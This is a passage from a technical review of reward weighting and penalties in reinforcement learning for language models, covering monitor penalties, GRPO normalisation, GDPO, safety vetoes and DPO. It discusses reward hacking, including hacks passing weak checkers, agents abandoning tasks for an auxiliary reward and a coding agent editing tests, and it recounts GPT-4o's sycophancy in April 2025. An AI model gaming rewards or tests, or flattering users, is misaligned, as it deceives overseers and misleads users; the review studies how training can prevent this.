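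*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) works out a special case in which a checker that uses little compute passes some responses, and a stronger verifier then finds that all of them are hacks. Suppose a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*. Lowering the caught hacks' reward only to *b* makes every advantage zero, and a smaller reduction leaves the hacks with positive advantages. Lowering it to 2*b* − *a* exactly reverses the original push towards the hacks. With rewards of 1 and 0, the reductions to *b* and 2*b* − *a* correspond to λ = 1 and λ = 2.

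If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, any reward below b completely reverses the push, because only the order of the rewards matters when a group has two distinct ones. A run on LeetCode programming problems is consistent with this, since a penalty of −0.25 suppressed hacking as −2.5 had, but it was only one run. Developers who use a monitor often base the penalty on the size of the task reward. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the penalty equal to the correctness reward by default and also tries half and double that amount.

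### A penalty recalculated for each group

The threshold changes from group to group, so the training program can calculate it for each one. Liao, Zhang and colleagues do this for creative writing in *RLMR*. A reward model scores the quality of a text, and a second model checks whether it follows instructions such as a word limit. A text that breaks any instruction loses δ from its quality score.

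In a group of n texts, k of which are violations, subtracting δ from each violation lowers the mean by kδ/n. Liao and colleagues require even the best-written violation to finish at least γ below the new mean, which gives

δ ≥ (n · r_max + n · γ − Σrᵢ) / (n − k)

where r_max is the highest original score among the violations and Σrᵢ is the sum of all the original scores. With right-or-wrong scores and γ = 0, this reduces to the share of wrong rollouts over the share of clean ones, as above.

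In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks an instruction, and γ is 1. The formula gives δ = (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first text, which is good and follows the instructions, becomes more likely. The second text still ranks above the third, which is poor but follows the instructions, because the method controls the sign of a violation's advantage and not its rank. When every text in a group is a violation, n − k is zero and no penalty can work, so the method discards the group.

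The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. The first benchmark measures writing quality, the second measures how often a judge preferred the text to a strong reference answer, and the last two measure instruction following. The fixed sum averages the two scores after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
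| Quality score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Instruction check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed sum | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without extra filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Comparing the fixed sum with RLMR without extra filtering isolates the effect of the adjusted penalty, since the full method also replaces uninformative groups with new prompts. The adjusted penalty accounts for about a quarter of the gain on WritingBench and about three quarters on ComplexBench. It seems to enforce the instructions, as designed, while much of the improvement in writing comes from the filtering.

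On three other models, the full method beat the fixed sum on every benchmark except for one model's score on ComplexBench. In a human evaluation of 200 samples, judges preferred RLMR's text to the fixed sum's in 33.5% of comparisons and to the quality-only model's in 45.5%, with ties allowed. The abstract's figure of 72.75% matches neither. Liao and colleagues tested only one fixed weighting, so a well-tuned λ might narrow the gap.

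### When normalisation cancels the weight

As in the test with a flawed grader, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel a weight when all rollouts in a group have the same main score. If every rollout is correct and some are flagged, a penalty weight of 0.01 and one of 100 produce the same update. When a model may abstain, the division can also cancel the intended size of a penalty for wrong answers.

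*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this effect directly, using agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. Agents received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. They also received a small extra reward, at most 0.1 per episode, for getting better at predicting their next observation.

The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but stopped completing tasks. Their success rate ended at 0% or 1% with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to that of agents without the extra reward.

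Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so the task reward was the same for every rollout. With sᵢ for a rollout's prediction score, s̄ for the group mean and σ_s for the standard deviation, the advantage was roughly

λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s

and λ drops out. The software made matters worse by normalising across all the steps of a group's episodes at once, up to 200 values, which allowed single steps to have advantages as large as 9. The cancellation is complete only while the extra reward causes most of the variation in the group. Wang's extra signal was a reward, but the algebra is the same for a penalty.

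### What a summed reward loses

Normalising a sum can also give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two rollouts scored 0 or 1 on each of two requirements, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives groups with totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) the same advantages, −0.7071 and +0.7071. (The paper's standard deviation divides by G − 1. The formula used earlier would give −1 and +1.) When one rollout fails both requirements, the other therefore gets the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both.

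Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations:

1. For each score separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that score's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, the group (0, 1) still gets −0.7071 and +0.7071, but (0, 2) now gets −1.4142 and +1.4142.

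*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, extends the point to continuous scores. Under GRPO, any two combinations of scores with the same weighted sum get the same advantage if the other rollouts stay the same. The paper reports that normalising accuracy, completeness and language quality separately produced better captions than using the summed reward.

However, if the weights correctly express what the developers want, two responses with the same sum are equally good, and the algorithm should treat them alike. GDPO also discards information, because it removes the size of the differences in each score. It helps most when the original scales were arbitrary, as they often are.

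GDPO also leaves some ties in place. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a three-rollout example in which one score is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). The second score is 1 minus the first, so the normalised scores cancel exactly, although they state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. A hybrid reward can have the same problem. If every correct rollout in a group cheated and every wrong one was honest, equal weights produce no update under either method.

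The measured gains over GRPO are mostly modest. In the maths runs, one score rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
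| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Too long | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The largest gain is 6.3 percentage points, on the AIME competition problems, but it mostly restores accuracy that the smaller model lost when GRPO shortened its answers. On some easier maths benchmarks, the two larger models did slightly better with GRPO. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs, which makes them more reliable than figures from a single run.

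Removing the division altogether did not help on the tool-calling task. Accuracy was 29.3%, and no response had the correct format. But Wang found that removing the division rescued training. A plausible explanation is that the division amplifies whichever score still varies when the others are tied. This helps if that score measures something the developers want, such as correct format, but does harm if the policy can satisfy it without doing the task.

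Separate normalisation does not make weights reliable either. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses hardly changed, because being brief is much easier than being right. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct, the gate from the earlier brevity experiments, had a larger effect. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable.

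Practical experience with GDPO has been less favourable. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports four attempts to normalise each score separately, all of which failed. Verma advises gating secondary rewards behind correctness. Small-scale failures can have many causes, but the advice agrees with the results of the larger experiments.

### A safety signal can still lose the vote

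Under GDPO, safety is one normalised score among several, and good results on the others can outweigh it. With two equally weighted scores, in the notation used above, a rollout that is correct but flagged gets √((1 − p)/p) for being correct and −√((1 − f)/f) for being flagged. The total is negative only if p is greater than f, that is, if more of the group's rollouts are correct than flagged. For example, if four rollouts in a group of eight are flagged and the only correct one is among them, that rollout gets 2.65 − 1 = +1.65, and training makes it more likely.

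Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, raise this objection in work on agents that talk to simulated dementia patients. Their GDPO baseline adds up five normalised scores, one of them for safety. A conversation in which the agent allows something dangerous, such as a second dose of medication, can still come out ahead if it scores well on the other four. Their method, T²-GRPO, keeps safety out of the sum:

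A = A_perf if the conversation is safe, and −16 if it is not

Here A_perf combines the performance scores, which T²-GRPO ranks within each group instead of dividing by a standard deviation. No combination of ranks can fall as low as −16, so every violation ends up below every safe conversation. The −16 is fixed, not relative to the group, so it also doesn't cancel out when all the conversations are unsafe.

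They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 scenarios and tested it on 200 others. Care quality is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Violations | Care quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The veto caused most of the drop in violations. Adding it to plain GDPO slightly lowered the quality of care, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more cautious policy. The full method avoided that loss by using ranked scores and feedback on each turn of the conversation.

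They did not try the simplest alternative, giving the safety score a larger weight within GDPO. In the two-score case, a large enough weight would also make every flagged success lose, but the necessary weight again varies with the mix of rollouts. A veto removes the need to find that weight. However, it also means that a single false alarm from the safety judge ranks a good conversation among the worst in its group.

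### Weights that follow what is left to learn

Another way to avoid fixed weights is to recalculate them during training, as He, Bi and colleagues (2026) do in *SAW*. They observe that a policy learns some objectives sooner than others. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness score levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, when the format score had barely begun to rise. Once nearly every rollout does well on a score, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but fixed weights still count them as much as before.

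In an example with four rollouts, only the first earns anything on a score that the policy has barely started to learn. It earns 0.04, which is 0.03 above the mean. On a second score, which the policy has almost mastered, the same rollout happens to fall 0.03 below the mean. These differences cancel, so the first rollout gets an advantage of zero, while a rollout that was merely lucky on the second score gets the highest advantage, +1.63. In a similar example, GDPO inflates random differences of 0.05 into normalised scores of ±1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement.

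Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) gives each score a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean:

wₖ = CVₖ / ΣCV, where CVₖ = σₖ / μₖ

Scores that still vary a lot relative to their average gain weight, and scores that have become uniform lose it.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised average tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 percentage points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. In summarisation, SAW raised a combined score out of 20 from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, while an existing method that computes a separate gradient for each score added about 160 to 190%.

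The experiments used only two scores at a time, both for qualities that developers wanted more of. With a penalty for a rare but serious fault, the formula could give the penalty too little weight and so reinforce the fault. Suppose half of all rollouts are correct and 99% are clean, with a safety score of 1 for a clean rollout and 0 for a flagged one. The coefficients of variation are 1 for correctness and about 0.1 for safety, so the effective λ is about 0.1. In a group of eight with four correct rollouts, one of them flagged, λ would have to exceed 4/7, or about 0.57, to make the flagged success less likely. The safety weight would rise as violations became more common, but only after training had reinforced them for a while. Developers can prevent this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, which He and colleagues allow for, but they then have to choose those priorities by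 hand.

Penalties complicate SAW further because the coefficient of variation makes sense only if the average score is positive. Scores that can be negative need a constant added first. Adding a constant does not affect the advantages in GRPO, but it changes the weights in SAW.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changing the mix of signals can have effects that developers don't notice before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

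OpenAI says it trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal can be positive or negative, and a thumbs-down usually indicates a problem, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

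Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not testing specifically for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was also a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to please the users who give those ratings should be expected to do well on them.

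By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

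Simple arithmetic can reproduce the explanation. If the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher, the candid answer has the higher total only while the weight on user feedback is below 0.6. The primary signal can also lose influence even if its weight stays the same. When an algorithm normalises the sum, adding an independent signal with the same variance reduces the primary signal's contribution to about 71% of what it was. OpenAI has not said which algorithm or weights it used, so it is unclear whether either calculation describes what happened.

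OpenAI's account is good evidence that the company added the feedback signal and released a sycophantic model, and that its tests missed the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that removed only the feedback signal. It also didn't say whether the primary signal penalised flattery explicitly or merely scored it lower, so the case doesn't show that a dedicated penalty failed or that one would have prevented the problem.

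## What rewarded and penalised samples each do to the model

Once the weights are set, each rollout has a positive or a negative advantage. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to repeat the response, but a negative one gives it no direct information about what to write instead.

### How one update changes the next token

For each position in a response, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

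Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how a sample changes the logits. Let y be the token that the policy sampled, π_y its probability, and R the reward, which is +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. A step of size η changes the logits by

sampled token y: +η · R · (1 − π_y)

every other token v: −η · R · π_v

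(Their formulas multiply both lines by π_y. PPO, GRPO and their own training runs divide by the token's probability at sampling time, which cancels that factor.)

Suppose either factoring or expanding would solve a maths problem, and the policy is choosing between three words, each treated as one token. The table shows the probabilities after one step with η = 0.5. The last row gives the entropy, −Σ π_v log π_v, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

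| Next word | Before | "Factor" rewarded | "Factor" penalised | "Guess" penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Expand | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Guess | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Rewarding "factor" makes "expand" less likely, even though there was no evidence that expanding would fail. If this happens often enough, the policy loses a valid method. Penalising "factor" raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.15 and 0.05. The probabilities shift more unevenly, with "expand" gaining about 86% of what "factor" loses, compared with 75% under a proportional split. A penalty therefore mostly shifts probability to the next most likely method, which helps only if that method is a good one.

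In the last column, penalising a word that was already unlikely raises the probability of "factor" almost as much as rewarding "factor" would, and slightly lowers the probability of "expand", which the policy never sampled. Penalising likely tokens increases entropy, but penalising unlikely ones can reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues point out two other properties of penalties. The factor 1 − π_y makes the update tiny for tokens that the policy is nearly certain of, so penalising a wrong answer does little damage to the ordinary grammar in it. (For the same reason, a penalty barely lowers the probability of a wrong token that starts at 0.99.) Penalties also stop once the policy no longer makes a mistake, because there are no more samples of it to penalise.

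### Training on only correct or only incorrect answers

To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model being trained wrote eight responses per problem. One version learned only from the correct responses and another only from the incorrect ones, while the PPO and GRPO runs used both. For the runs that used only one kind of response, they had to switch off reward normalisation because it cancels identical rewards.

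They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k for a large k shows how many problems are within the model's reach. To estimate it, they generated n responses per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with n = 256.

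| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Only penalising incorrect answers gave almost the same first-attempt accuracy on MATH as PPO and GRPO. Given 256 attempts, the model also solved at least as many problems as the untrained model. Only rewarding correct answers improved accuracy too, but the model solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had many attempts. On MATH, it fell behind from four attempts onwards. Entropy on held-out problems followed a similar pattern, dropping quickly when only correct answers were rewarded, staying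 near its starting level when only incorrect answers were penalised, and declining gradually with PPO and GRPO.

The AIME figures at 256 attempts, 53.3% and 46.7%, deserve limited weight because they differ by only two of the exam's 30 problems.

The most striking result came from Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested in its non-thinking mode, where it answers without first reasoning at length. The incorrect-only run reached 94.0% Pass@1 on MATH, against 93.9% for GRPO. Correct-only training did not improve the model, and on MATH it made Pass@k significantly worse.

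However, the original model already scored 94.5% in its thinking mode. The penalties seem to have moved it from a weak habit to a strong ability it already had, as the gradient formulas would predict. The result does not show that penalties can teach a model something new.

The paper's proposed method, Weighted-REINFORCE, learns from both correct and incorrect samples but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. It had the best MATH accuracy and nearly the full Pass@256. In an experiment reported in the appendix, training only on incorrect samples began to make the model worse after hundreds of gradient steps, a problem that Weighted-REINFORCE avoided.

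This weight applies to the advantages, unlike the penalty weight λ, which changes the reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalisation would cancel out any reduction in the reward for correct answers, so developers who want penalised samples to count for more have to weight the advantages directly.

### When one kind of sample is not enough

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and concluded, more pessimistically, that training needs both rewarded and penalised samples. They used a different set of maths problems, trained for 300 steps, and chose DAPO as the method that learns from both.

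| Model | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began guessing answers without reasoning | No steady progress; garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

Their general claim that training on only one kind of sample harms reasoning is therefore too strong for the first model, the only one both teams tested. On that model, training on incorrect samples alone roughly matched DAPO on Pass@32.

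Qwen3-8B-Base failed in opposite ways under correct-only and incorrect-only training. With correct-only training, its responses became shorter and shorter until it gave just a final answer. This scheme rewards lucky guesses and doesn't directly penalise wrong ones, so nothing pushes the policy away from guessing. With incorrect-only training, each update moved probability from likely tokens to less likely ones, and no correct samples pulled it back. Eventually the policy was sampling tokens unrelated to the problem.

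Tang and colleagues then kept both kinds of sample and multiplied the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size. Doubling the weight on correct samples had about the same effect as halving the weight on incorrect ones. More weight on correct samples made the training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened responses. Validation results were best when correct samples had half the weight of incorrect ones, although they ran this test only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

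They also varied the weights of individual tokens. Penalising the likely tokens in incorrect responses more heavily raised entropy, and penalising the unlikely ones more heavily lowered it, as in the three-word example. Their method, A3PO, uses this finding. It initially doubles the advantages of the least likely fifth of tokens in correct responses and the most likely fifth in incorrect responses, and gradually reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 48.7% over five benchmarks, against 44.1% for DAPO. Without the gradual reduction, its average on the three maths benchmarks fell from 53.2% to 51.8%.

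Reducing the weight of penalised samples matters partly because it can help keep training stable. Training systems often generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that penalised samples widen this gap, and that giving them more weight widens it further, which can make training collapse.

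### Questions without a right answer

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers need another way to decide which samples to treat as good. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) count a response as positive if its reward is at least the group mean and negative otherwise, the same threshold GRPO uses. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese medical datasets, RJUA for urology and CMD for general medicine. The reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, a model's rating of how closely the meaning matched, and a judge's rating of the reasoning.

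The table shows how performance changed with the weight on positive samples when negative samples had a weight of 1. Each figure averages the overlap and meaning scores, for single responses and for the best of eight.

| Weight on positive samples | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative samples only) | 0.662 | 0.521 |
| 0.05 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
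| 5 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Positive samples only | 0.635 | 0.457 |
| EAPO | 0.664 | 0.516 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative samples should count about five times as much as positive ones. The results on RJUA fit this, but on CMD the best average came from using no positive samples. The dip at 0.05 on RJUA has no obvious explanation, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

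The result depends even more on the choice of measure. The averages leave out the judge's score, which on CMD strongly favoured the model trained only on positive samples, by 0.783 to 0.544. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which positive samples improve answer quality and negative samples keep answers varied.

EAPO sets the positive weight automatically from the policy's entropy:

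w = 0.2 · H_t / H_0

where H_t is the current entropy and H_0 the entropy at the start, with w limited to between 0 and 2. If entropy halves, the weight falls to 0.1, which slows the loss of variety. If entropy doubles, the weight rises to 0.4, which pulls the policy back towards responses that scored well.

In the main comparison, EAPO narrowly beats a fixed weight of 0.1, but in an appendix, a fixed weight of 0.2 beats EAPO on RJUA, 0.672 to 0.664. EAPO's advantage is that it needs less tuning. Varying its starting weight from 0.05 to 0.2 changed the overlap score on RJUA by 0.011, compared with 0.074 for fixed weights over the same range. EAPO also kept entropy stable during training, whereas entropy collapsed with GRPO and grew out of control with negative samples alone.

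### Why the results differ

No experiment isolates why Zhu and colleagues succeeded with incorrect samples alone while Tang and colleagues mostly did not. The starting model is probably the largest factor. A penalty shifts probability towards other responses that were already likely under the policy, so it works well when those responses are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning before reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B could revert to its thinking mode. Qwen3-8B-Base had no such training in long reasoning. This explanation doesn't account for the DeepSeek model, which got worse even though it had learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions.

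The training schedule is another likely factor. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates, compared with 4 for Zhu and colleagues, so many of their updates used samples from an earlier version of the policy. Tang and colleagues may also have trained long enough to reach the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps.

The teams agree more about how to weight the samples than about training on one kind alone. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO on each of the three models, by about one percentage point on average. The weights of 0.1 and 0.5 are also closer in effect than they look. Normalised advantages give the correct and incorrect samples in a group the same total weight, so halving one side gives a ratio of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues use raw rewards, so the totals also depend on how many samples are correct. Once the policy is right 80%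 of the time, a weight of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.4.

A weak starting model can still be trained with strong penalties if some of its samples are correct. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives extra weight to prompts that the policy usually fails. In one version, every wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and every correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of correct answers in the group. A single success among 16 attempts therefore gets an advantage of 15, and a group with no successes still produces an update.

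Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on number puzzles rose from about 2.5% to about 80% with this weighting and to 74% with GRPO. Models that began at 30% to 40% after earlier fine-tuning gained nothing from this weighting. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from penalising groups without successes and how much from amplifying rare successes.

### When only the failures are certain

Developers sometimes have a reason not to reward any samples. A program that fails a unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B, before training, wrote programs that passed the public tests but were still wrong. Of the programs that passed, 20.7% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 64.5% were wrong on the TACO benchmark. Rewarding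 every program that passes would therefore reinforce many faulty ones.

Their method, NOPO, never rewards a pass, and it limits the penalties in two ways to prevent the drift into garbled text. For each failed response, it computes Δ, the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. The size of the penalty is proportional to

sigmoid(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

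where β controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the response becomes much rarer than it was under the reference policy. NOPO also multiplies each group's update by the share of its responses that passed. A group of 16 with four passes gets a quarter of the full weight, and a group where everything failed gets none, because it contains no sign of a better alternative. Heckel and colleagues do the opposite with such groups, but their training also includes correct answers that it can trust.

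The table gives results on CodeContests for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With many attempts, NOPO solved far more problems than either the untrained model or GRPO. On the first attempt, GRPO was more than ten points ahead, even though some of the programs it reinforced were wrong. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, NOPO's first-attempt accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO suits systems that generate many candidates and can reliably choose among them. For users who see only one answer, GRPO's rewards were useful despite being imperfect.

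NOPO also depends on the checker catching most failures. In a test on olympiad maths, the checker was a language model that flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. NOPO finished slightly behind GRPO with Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models tested.

### Learning from stored good and bad examples

The methods described so far penalise responses that the policy has just produced. Older methods, which need less compute, learn from a fixed set of examples. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to reduce repetitive text, adds a loss of −log(1 − π_c) for each unwanted token c. Each gradient step lowers that token's logit in proportion to its probability π_c, so the updates shrink as the token becomes less likely.

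Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimises

−log sigmoid( β · [ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

where π_ref is the starting model. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training, which made it popular. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, dropped the need for pairs. It compares each response with a shared reference point, so a simple label of good or bad is enough.

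The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while that of the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred response goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, so the loss falls. But the model now gives the preferred response half as often, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.70 to 0.89.

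*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and reports sharp drops in the likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop for preferred responses "likelihood displacement" and investigate where the lost probability goes. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

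Their explanation is that a model represents each token as a vector, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, the words lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards agreement. The update therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" most. The more two responses have in common, the more their shared meaning cancels out of the difference.

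In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They were able to prevent this by removing the pairs whose responses were most similar inside the model. For each pair they computed

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

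where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the two responses, and they discarded the pairs with the highest scores. This worked better than the common remedy of adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

### Why fresh samples are safer

In the three-word example, penalising the unlikely word "guess" lowered its logit by 0.45, while penalising "factor" lowered its logit by only 0.20. A stored bad example can push logits down in this way on every pass through the data, however rare the response has become. DPO weakens this push as the gap between the two responses grows, but it still applies the full push at first, even to a response that was already rare.

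When the policy supplies its own samples, it rarely produces a rare response, so training rarely penalises it. If every occurrence of a token earns a penalty, the average push on its logit per sample is proportional to

π_y · (1 − π_y)

That is 0.24 for a token with a probability of 0.6, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01. The penalty weakens as the fault becomes rarer, much as in unlikelihood training. PPO and GRPO also limit the penalty from samples they reuse. Once an update has lowered a penalised token's probability by a set fraction, typically 20%, that sample stops pushing it down.

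Fresh samples reduce the risk but don't remove it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found the same problem in GRPO. For each maths question that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, they applied a single GRPO update on that question alone and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. It barely rose for many questions and fell for some. When the update ignored the incorrect responses, the probability usually rose much more.

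The effect was strongest when the incorrect responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalises the good steps in these responses along with the bad ones. Hybrid rewards can easily create such cases. If a coding agent writes a correct fix and then edits the tests, a penalty large enough to make the response's advantage negative also makes the tokens of the fix less likely.

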